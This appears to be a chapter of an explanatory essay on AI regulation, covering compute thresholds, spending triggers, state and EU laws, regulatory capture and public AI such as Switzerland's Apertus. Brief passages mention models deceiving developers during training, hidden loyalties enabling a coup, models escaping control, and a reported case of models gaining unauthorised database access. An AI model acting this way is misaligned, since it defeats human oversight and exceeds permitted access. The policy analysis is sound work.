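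A Trump executive order tells federal agencies to choose models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but it is unclear how biased a model must be before an agency should reject it. Frazier and Reddie cite Washington Post tests in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time. ChatGPT-5.5 leaned left in the vast majority of its answers. If agencies read the order strictly, they would therefore have to reject most models on the market, but a loose reading would let officials pick whichever model they agreed with.

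Frazier and Reddie would rather compare models' judgments with the public's. For example, on police work, a panel of randomly chosen citizens would study realistic cases, hear the competing arguments, and give a decision with reasons. The models would get the same material, and agencies would favour the model whose decisions and reasons came closest to the panel's. An independent commission would run the process, and its members would serve staggered six-year terms so that no president could quickly replace them.

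They acknowledge several problems. A model could score well by repeating the public's mistakes, and companies might train their models to pass the test. The public has no single view on abortion or guns for a model to match. The panel's answer on technical subjects such as bank regulation would depend heavily on who wrote its briefing.

A model that reasons about ordinary cases, such as traffic stops, much as a typical citizen does might still follow an illegal order to help round up protesters. The panels could consider such orders too, and legislators could use their answers to decide which ones a government's AI must refuse. Otherwise, what the AI refuses will mostly depend on how a company trained it and what the government made the company agree to in the contract.

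## Rules on activities, on models and on companies

Unlike a contract between an AI company and a government agency, which binds only those two parties, a law can bind everyone. Legislators first have to decide whom and what the law covers, and for AI they have mostly considered rules on activities, on models and on companies.

*Activity-based regulation* sets rules for what anyone may do, whatever technology or company is involved. For example, a law against giving voters the wrong election date to stop them from voting applies whether someone uses a telephone or a chatbot. When the activity is a use of AI, writers on AI policy also call this use-based regulation.

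*Model-based regulation* applies when an AI model has a certain property, usually that its developer used at least a set number of calculations to train it. That number, such as 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), is called a *compute threshold*.

*Entity-based regulation* applies when an organisation has a certain property, such as spending more than a set sum on AI research each year.

### "Same activity, same regulation"

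Financial regulators had a version of this argument when large technology companies began to offer payments and loans. Banks complained that they faced stricter rules than these new rivals, and the industry coined the slogan "same activity, same regulation". Regulators took an interest too, because they didn't want companies to do a bank's work without a bank's obligations. In *Regulating fintech*, a speech to a working group of the European Parliament, Restoy (2021) accepts the idea for consumer protection and money laundering. A misleading loan agreement hurts the customer just as much whether it comes from a bank or a phone app.

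But two lenders can make identical loans and create very different risks. Suppose each lends £100 million and loses £10 million of it. One lent its shareholders' money, so only they bear the loss. The other lent £5 million of its own and £95 million from people's savings accounts. It now has £90 million to cover £95 million of savings, and savers who hear about it will all want their money at once. Restoy concludes that regulators have to look at everything a bank does together, and that big technology companies in finance need more rules of this kind.

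In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) define an activity-based rule as one that restricts a single activity and that regulators set by looking at that activity alone, such as a limit on how much anyone can lend against a house of a given value. An entity-based rule restricts a combination of activities inside one firm. A bank's capital requirement, for example, ties how much the bank lends to how much of its own money is at risk. Borio and colleagues recommend activity rules where an activity can go wrong by itself and a rule about it alone can prevent that, and entity rules where the danger is that a whole firm fails. They add that regulators can use both at once.

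These definitions depend on what a rule restricts, while writers on AI usually sort rules by what makes them apply to someone. The two approaches can classify the same rule differently. If a regulator sets tougher standards for payment companies with a large market share, Borio and colleagues would still call the standards activity-based, because they restrict only payments. Someone sorting by what makes a rule apply would notice that the standards depend partly on the company's size.

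The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A forged letter to an air quality board does the same damage whoever sends it, so a rule against forging letters makes sense. A company that trains models, guards the methods behind them and uses the models to build their successors is more like a bank, because a failure in one part can spread to the rest.

### Two meanings of "entity-based"

In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, Sanders firmly favours activity-based over "entity-based" regulation. But his examples of entity-based regulation are limits on how many parameters a model may have or how many operations a developer may use to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call such limits model-based. They use "entity-based" only for rules that depend on a trait of the company, and they favour such rules.

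Although Sanders uses the same word as Ball and Ramakrishnan, he was arguing against model-based regulation as defined above, not against their proposal. They distrust compute thresholds for much the same reasons he does, but disagree with him about what to use instead.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Sanders doesn't think legislators should have to keep up with engineering. He points to DeepSeek as evidence that developers can do a lot with far fewer resources, so a law that applies only to very large models will miss capable cheap ones. A rule about what people may do needs no revision when capable models get cheaper. Someone who forges letters from constituents breaks the same law whether they use the best model of 2026, an older model or no AI at all.

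Ball and Ramakrishnan show how the problem arose with SB 1047, a Californian bill from 2024. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to plan against disasters such as mass casualties. No research had found that models become dangerous at that threshold. Most supporters meant it as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4, assuming that better models would need more training. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned to reason through a question before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer operations than the threshold.

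Models like o1 also do better the longer they compute on each question, and a limit on training doesn't cover that extra computation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models the institute tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A larger token budget made it possible to finish the attack without further training.

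Even the training total is hard to define. Suppose a company's training run breaks down after 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the company restarts from a copy saved at 3 × 10²⁵ and continues to 9 × 10²⁵. The model stays under the threshold if the law excludes the work that had to be repeated, but counting everything the chips did brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ and puts the model over. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about the computing used to make artificial training data and about models that keep learning after release. Two states could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be over the threshold in one and under it in the other.

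Newer figures strengthen Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another contributor there, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10²⁶. Ball and Ramakrishnan had expected the most powerful models to pass any threshold of the time within a few years, and the very largest may have done so. But a threshold of 10²⁶ would still have missed most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

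Legislators could lower the threshold. A draft federal bill from Anthropic sets it at 10²⁵ FLOPs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) carries a post in which David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. Going by Kaplan's figure, Sacks's estimate is at least ten times too high for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. But he is probably right that smaller developers will reach 10²⁵ as computing gets cheaper. Compliance costs them proportionally more than it costs Anthropic.

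Limits could also be based on something other than computing. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set themselves limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Better methods lower the loss just as extra computing does, so a limit on loss would cover an efficient model that falls below a compute threshold. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for limits. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, and which produced much of o1's improvement.

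Activity rules can go out of date too, though usually more slowly. The surveillance laws that Dario Amodei complained about to the Pentagon regulate an activity, and AI has changed how much surveillance they allow in practice. So an activity rule keeps working after a new technology arrives only if the technology doesn't make the activity much more harmful.

### Objections to regulating uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan make three main objections to relying on use-based rules for the most advanced AI. The simplest is that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, because there are an enormous number and people have not thought of some of them yet. Most legislators are also not experts on AI. They may write today's assumptions about how to run a business or a school into law, and so forbid better ways of doing it.

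Their next objection is that the burden falls on users, who greatly outnumber developers. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025 and that resembled proposals in at least a dozen other states. It would have required developers, distributors and all users except small businesses to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that made important decisions about consumers, such as decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and health care. That may be reasonable for a bank that uses AI to refuse mortgages, but the bill's definition of a decision also included smaller choices leading up to it. A company might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement, and another to ask a chatbot for help with the job description.

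HB 1709 is mainly an argument against one kind of activity rule. The bill would have required paperwork before anyone had done anything wrong, and only from companies that used AI. Sanders wants laws about what people are allowed to do, whether or not they use AI. A ban on refusing applicants because of their race is one such law. It creates no extra work for a company that advertises a job on social media, but somebody has to notice the discrimination and prove it, usually after the applicants have been turned down.

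The hardest objection to answer is that some risks arise before anyone uses the model. A model might learn to deceive its developer during training, and the people who later use it would have little chance of noticing. If a company guards its most valuable training methods badly, a foreign government might steal them. An employee might sabotage the systems meant to keep the company's models safe. Much of this was still hypothetical when Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have since exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission.

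Another danger of this kind is a secret loyalty, the hidden instruction that could let one person use a government's AI in a coup. Training a model is an activity even though it isn't a use, so legislators could ban planting a secret loyalty without mentioning any company or any number of operations. The ban would do little unless someone outside the company could find out what had happened during training, which requires inspections or regular reports. Demanding those from every business that uses a chatbot would be unreasonable, so legislators still have to decide which companies these requirements should cover.

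### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose those companies by how much they spend. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They present the sum as an illustration, and legislators could instead count only spending on computing. Legislators would decide separately what the law requires, which could range from publishing information about risks and safety tests to the licences and constant inspections that nuclear power stations have.

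Anthropic would far exceed the threshold of $1 billion a year in research spending. Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that presumably went on serving customers, but research spending would still be well above $1 billion a year. In 2023, the figure for computing and infrastructure was $433 million, so Anthropic would probably not have qualified then.

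Spending has some practical advantages over computing power as a trigger for regulation. Companies already keep accounts, and legislators who know nothing about training methods can understand them. A high enough threshold exempts startups. The law also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or selling.

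A developer might try to stay below a regulatory spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would fail, because banking and labour law can already treat companies under common control as one. An attempt would also be easy to spot, because there are perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous abilities will spread to developers who spend far less. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier, so a model that only a $10 billion company can build in January may be available to download by summer. They admit they have no very good answer for a world in which many people have models with dangerous abilities. Even then, they expect the largest developers to need separate rules, because those companies will run into new dangers first.

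The proposal also has a narrower purpose than Sanders's. It deals with risks from the most advanced systems, such as deception, large cyberattacks and biological weapons, and explicitly excludes facial recognition and software that processes insurance claims. A country could follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's design and still let its police buy facial recognition in response to protests, as Chinese police forces did. Ball now works at OpenAI, one of the companies the trigger would cover, but he wrote the paper before joining.

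### Three cases

Three invented cases show how much depends on the trigger.

A political consultant downloads a small open-weight model and runs it on rented computers, spending $50,000. The model holds thousands of conversations with voters, who think they are talking to a volunteer.

A company spends $2 billion a year on AI research. It trains 20 models, each with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and uses them to improve one another. It has not released any of them yet.

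A state benefits agency buys a model from a software supplier and uses it to refuse disability claims automatically. Training the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the agency does no AI research of its own.

| Case | Rule on the activity | Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Trigger of $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant with undisclosed chatbots | Can apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
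| Company that spends $2 billion | Does not apply yet | Does not apply | Applies |
| Agency that automates refusals | Can apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

An activity rule could require anyone who uses a machine to campaign by text to disclose it. The consultant would break this rule no matter how small the model was. The violation would be hard to detect because no AI company monitors the model. A voter would have to become suspicious, or an employee would have to report it. Restoy describes a milder form of this problem in finance, where supervisors seem to enforce the same rules against money laundering more strictly at banks than elsewhere. A disclosure rule might likewise be enforced more strictly against well-known campaigns than against obscure consultants.

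Training the company's 20 models took 10²⁷ operations in total, ten times the threshold, but the threshold applies to each model separately and none of them reaches it. The company hasn't broken a rule about uses either, since it hasn't sold anything or deceived anyone. The spending trigger covers the company from the first year, when the government may most want to know what the models can do. Legislators could write an activity rule about training itself, but as with secret loyalties, they would still have to say which developers must report.

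An activity rule could require the agency to give a written reason for every refusal and allow an appeal to a person who can reverse it. The rule would apply equally whether the refusal came from a language model, a simple formula or a clerk. Australia's Robodebt scandal supports this broad scope, because the government sent out the mistaken notices without using a language model.

The threshold would not help much even if the agency had bought a larger model. The law would cover the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and might require it to publish its safety tests, but the agency could go on refusing claims as before. The spending trigger has the same limitation when the supplier is a company like OpenAI. In both cases the duties apply only to the company that built the model, unless legislators also write rules for its customers.

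### Combining triggers

Legislators can combine triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider laws that would apply to any company that has trained at least one model above a threshold, and would cover all of the company's risky activities, including how it protects its secrets. They regard this as a sensible step towards a trigger based on the company alone, though counting operations would still be difficult.

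In December 2026, California's legislature received a bill of this type, SB 27. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, describe it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). The bill would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Among other things, it would limit how much of their computing these developers could devote to that research.

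Requiring both conditions addresses much of Sacks's complaint, because a startup that passes 10²⁵ operations would stay outside the law until it spent $1 billion a year. The lower threshold also avoids the gap that Kaplan's figure exposed. The invented company with 20 models would meet both conditions, since each of its models took five times the required number of operations. The consultant and the benefits agency would meet neither, so a state that adopted SB 27 would still need separate rules about deceiving voters and refusing claims.

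## Whether rules on activities can prevent concentrated power

A rule on activities can stop a campaign from deceiving voters or an agency from refusing claims without a reason. But an organisation may gain power through many acts that nobody would think to forbid. Suppose a city's benefits office buys software that checks claims, its police buy cameras that recognise faces, and its prosecutors buy a program that transcribes phone calls. Each office may follow every rule on using its system. If the mayor's office then links the three systems, one person can see who went to a protest and what they said about it afterwards, and can flag their benefit claims for review.

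### Risks that come from combining activities

When large technology companies moved into finance, regulators were licensing each line of business separately. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, objected to this approach. *Regulating big techs in finance* (Carstens, Claessens and colleagues, 2021) argued that the concentration of market power and the control of data created new problems, and called for rules on the companies themselves. Restoy, one of the economists, gives the example of firms that sell both an operating system and a browser. Such a firm can use its operating system to push people towards its browser, even if neither product is harmful on its own. Restoy also warns that competition authorities usually act after the event, which may be too late to undo the damage.

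In *Big tech regulation*, Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues (2022) call activity rules essential but incomplete. They describe two ways to regulate a whole group of companies. *Segregation* requires the group to run its financial business separately from the rest, and limits the data and computers the two can share. *Inclusion* leaves the group in one piece but requires the parent company to meet requirements for all of it. Ehrentraud and colleagues consider segregation simpler and bolder, and inclusion better tailored to particular risks.

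Either could apply to AI. Google rents chips to Anthropic, its competitor, and segregation could stop the Google staff who see Anthropic's computing orders from sharing that information with the staff who build Gemini.

The economists wrote about payments and loans and did not measure political power. Their argument also applies to AI companies, because the advantage there also comes from owning several businesses at once. But the economists' proposed rules would not apply to the mayor, because a city government is not a technology company.

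### Activities that build power

Legislators can make rules about activities that are themselves ways of gaining power. Merger law lets a government stop one company from buying another. A US judge found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, and in September 2025 barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini app. Three months later, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp.

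Competition law is only partly activity-based. American law forbids certain ways of getting or keeping a monopoly, but not monopoly itself, and an exclusive deal that is legal for a small company can be illegal for a dominant one. If customers prefer its product, a company can grow from 20% to 60% of a market in eight years without breaking any of these rules.

Companies can also rearrange an activity to avoid its legal definition. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models, without buying the company. Britain's competition authority decided this counted as a merger but allowed it.

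A lobbying rule could require anyone who pays for a mass letter-writing campaign to put their name on it. Under such a requirement, officials in Los Angeles would have known who paid for the 20,000 comments against their heat pump rules. The requirement would apply equally to a gas company and an environmental charity.

The main advantage of activity rules is that they can bind governments as well as firms. A ban on tracking people's faces in public can cover the police, a shopping centre and the company that sells them the technology.

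### Laws on AI and large platforms in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act regulates both activities and models. It bans some uses of AI, including scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and building facial recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. It classes other uses as high-risk, including hiring, deciding on public benefits and trying to influence how people vote. Those uses will require risk management, records and human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and the strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

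The EU's Digital Markets Act is mainly entity-based. Its duties, such as not favouring their own products in search rankings, fall on companies it calls "gatekeepers". It identifies gatekeepers largely by size, using thresholds such as a market value of €75 billion and a platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act's 2022 list of covered services includes search engines and cloud computing but not AI models.

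California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act combine the other two triggers. Their main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state.

| Provision | Kind of rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | Activity | In force since February 2025 |
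| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Activity | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Entity | Gatekeepers' duties in force since March 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Model and entity | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Model and entity | Starts in January 2027 |

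The EU postponed the activity rules that matter most to ordinary people's dealings with government, after officials and companies complained that the technical standards were not ready. Until those rules apply, if an AI refuses someone's benefit claim, that person has to rely on older laws, such as data protection and discrimination laws.

The Act also leaves a large gap for governments. It doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It generally bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, but a country can permit it for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. An intelligence service that compiled files on religious leaders, as the Chinese office did, could argue that the Act didn't cover it.

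The Digital Markets Act has produced the clearest penalties. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million over how it asked users to consent to the use of their data. Apple's fine was about 0.15% of its yearly sales, against a legal maximum of 10%. The Act also requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, but the Commission must use merger law to block one.

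In February 2026, a campaign group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required. OpenAI replied that the plan didn't require them for that model. The dispute illustrates a weakness in the law, which holds companies to promises they write themselves. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

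Neither state law is aimed at concentrated power. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The harm must come through weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks carried out by AI, or a model that evades its developer's control. A model secretly loyal to the head of the company that built it would still be under the control of someone at that company, so the company's published plan might never mention the danger.

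### Whether states may make their own rules

The Trump administration has tried for a year to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress has not passed a law to preempt, or override, theirs. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the administration's attempts. In December 2025, an executive order told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, says neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

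Pressure can work even when the legal argument is untested. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast describes the new law as based on notice, and EPIC complains that it drops many safety and testing requirements. The original Act mostly regulated activities, covering important decisions on matters such as jobs and housing, so such rules are no safer from federal pressure than rules on developers.

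The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. The bill as introduced would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still regulate the businesses that deploy AI and the people who use it, so they would keep most activity rules.

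On 19 November, Trahan proposed that federal law should instead be a floor, so that states could keep stronger protections. Somebody would have to decide which protections are stronger, which is difficult when one law requires more audits and another requires faster reports. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. President Trump could veto a bill he considers too strict.

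### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules, or the officials who enforce them, come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Critics of the AI industry have two versions in mind: a rule may cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, or a large company may write the rule.

The accusation returned on 30 November 2026, when Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to regulate the most advanced AI. He wants developers to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The government could block a model's training or release if the danger to the public was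 unacceptable.

David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint that the assessments and tests are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and reports his view that the plan would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for themselves. He is right that fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If the assessments and tests cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, and one with $40 million would spend 25%.

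The obvious answer is to exempt small companies. If the law applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the main duties in California do, the same $10 million would never exceed 2% of revenue. Sacks came close to accepting this in the October post carried by 24/7 Wall St., where he wrote that some of the ideas in Anthropic's draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

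VandeHei and Allen reply instead that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. The two replies conflict, because an exemption protects competition but leaves out some dangerous models, and a law that covers those models will burden startups. For preventing concentrated power, the exemption seems better, because a company with $40 million in revenue is unlikely to dominate a government. A law against biological weapons might still need to cover that company.

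The waiting period is also hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead. It would apply to a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", so a rival with a weaker model could keep using it while the leader waited. But Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, and a rule that delayed everyone equally would leave it in front. The effect on competition would depend on details the proposal doesn't specify.

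Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The EU's new liability rules, which start on 9 December, let people claim compensation for defective software without proving that the maker was careless. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

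Liability works badly against concentrated power. Someone whose computer catches fire can point to the damage and seek compensation. But if an AI company gains influence over Congress, each of 340 million Americans loses a very small amount, and none has an injury that a court would recognise.

### When a company drafts the bill

The stronger evidence for capture came in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal government work, said policymakers had wanted to know what its ideas would look like as legislation. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this explanation and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for.

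Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. Developers would have been allowed to pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

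Sacks objected that the bill covered too many companies, while safety advocates objected that it required too little of Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Both complaints could be right, since a law can burden startups and still require little of the company that drafted it.

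Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. By the end of November, Amodei was writing that federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The leak seems to have had some effect, though nobody outside the company can say how much of the change it explains. Critics could object only because a journalist obtained the text. Requiring legislators to publish any bill text they receive from a company would be an activity rule, and it would cost startups almost nothing.

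VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House but Congress had passed nothing. If the companies had captured Congress completely, they might have got the law they were asking for by now. But the delay doesn't prove good faith either, because a company loses very little by publicly asking for regulation while Congress does nothing.

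### A government that can block training

A government that can stop a company from training a model gains power over that company. It could use that power for safety, or it could offer to approve a model in return for something unrelated to safety. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to exclude the company from defence work. If officials could also have blocked training, they could have threatened to block Anthropic's next model too.

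Amodei tries to address this by asking for a "well-defined administrative process" that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature. Lifland supports the power despite "many huge problems" because he considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

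Under the threshold in Anthropic's leaked draft, a government would have to show an imminent risk to more than 50 people to block a model. This would make it hard for the government to block a model because its developer criticised the president, but also hard to block one that several experts think is dangerous for reasons they can't yet demonstrate. Each change that makes the power to block models more useful for safety also gives the official who holds it more discretion.

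Legislators can reduce that conflict by dividing the power, for example by having one body judge the risk and another issue the order. The order could expire after 60 days unless a court renewed it, and the law could require the government to publish its reasons, except for details that would help an attacker. It also matters whether the rules bind the government's own projects. If officials could halt training at every private company while an intelligence agency carried on, the state might gain exclusive access to advanced AI, which makes a coup easier.

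A power to block training would still be narrower than a power to direct it. The government could delay Claude, but to make Claude obey a minister it would also need another law or the cooperation of Anthropic's engineers.

### Harms that need other laws

Rules on activities work best against identifiable harmful acts that somebody can notice, such as the refusal of a benefit claim. They are much less effective against secret acts, such as planting a hidden loyalty in a model, unless inspectors can look for them.

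When a company becomes dominant by selling a better product, it may have done nothing that a rule could forbid. Competition authorities can block its next merger, and legislators can give it duties that smaller rivals don't have, as the Digital Markets Act does. These measures would preserve alternatives for customers and government agencies, but they would not stop the owners from spending their profits on politics.

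That requires campaign finance law, where American legislators have limited options. The Supreme Court protects unlimited independent spending but generally allows laws that require donors to give their names. Public money can also strengthen the weaker side. New York City gives qualifying candidates for city office up to $8 for each dollar they raise in small donations from residents. A $20 gift can be worth $180 to a candidate, which helps candidates with many poor supporters more than those with a few rich ones.

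Governments need limits too. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it. According to saanyaojha in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei's June essay on AI policy also calls for restrictions on data brokers, limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons, and a right for citizens to use AI when they deal with the state. The right to use AI could help someone challenge a benefits decision, and the restrictions on brokers would reduce what the agency could know about them.

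Legislators can also regulate how a government combines its activities. A 1988 US law generally requires federal agencies to have a written agreement before they match their computer records to check people's benefits. The agencies must also verify what they find and let the person respond before cutting payments. A city could adopt similar rules for the mayor who wants to link cameras, phone transcripts and benefit claims. These rules would protect people only if a court or an independent official could see when the systems had been linked and order the city to separate them.

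## Publicly built AI models and how they compare

Laws can limit what companies and governments do with AI, but they don't provide AI models. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that democracies also need *public AI*, meaning models, computing or services that public or non-profit bodies build or run for public purposes. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore have each tried to build public AI. Their projects differ considerably, partly because each country made different things public.

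### What can be public

An AI service has at least five parts. The *computing* is the chips and data centres that train the model, and the *data* is the text it learns from. The *model* is a file of numbers, which its developer can publish or keep secret. Someone has to run the *service*, which is the servers and website people use to ask the model questions. Someone also has to make the *decisions*, such as what the model should refuse to do and what to build next.

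A project can be public in some of these parts and private in others. If a city runs Qwen on its own servers, the service is public, but Alibaba, a Chinese company, chose the data and trained the model. The city's documents stay on its servers, and Alibaba can't switch the model off. But nobody in the city can find out exactly what data Alibaba used, and if Alibaba stops publishing new versions, the city will have to keep using an old one.

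Antoine Bosselut, who co-leads the Swiss project, warns in Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* (2026) that the makers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut Switzerland off overnight. That risk is a good reason to run a service within the country, which Switzerland could do with any downloaded model. The case for training a model from scratch depends more on who controls the data, the decisions and future versions.

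### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, developed Apertus (Latin for "open") with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the supercomputing centre and the board that oversees the universities paid for most of it, with contributions from partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom.

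The Apertus model has two versions, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the larger one was trained on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Its training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The training text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English.

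The Apertus developers used only openly available data and tried to respect the wishes of the people who had published it. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies' software to stay away. Most developers who respect these files check them only when they collect a page, so text collected in 2015 stays in the data even if the owner objected in 2024. The Apertus team checked the January 2025 files of the largest websites and removed all text collected since 2013 from sites that had opted out. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If a site had no such file, the team assumed it could use the text.

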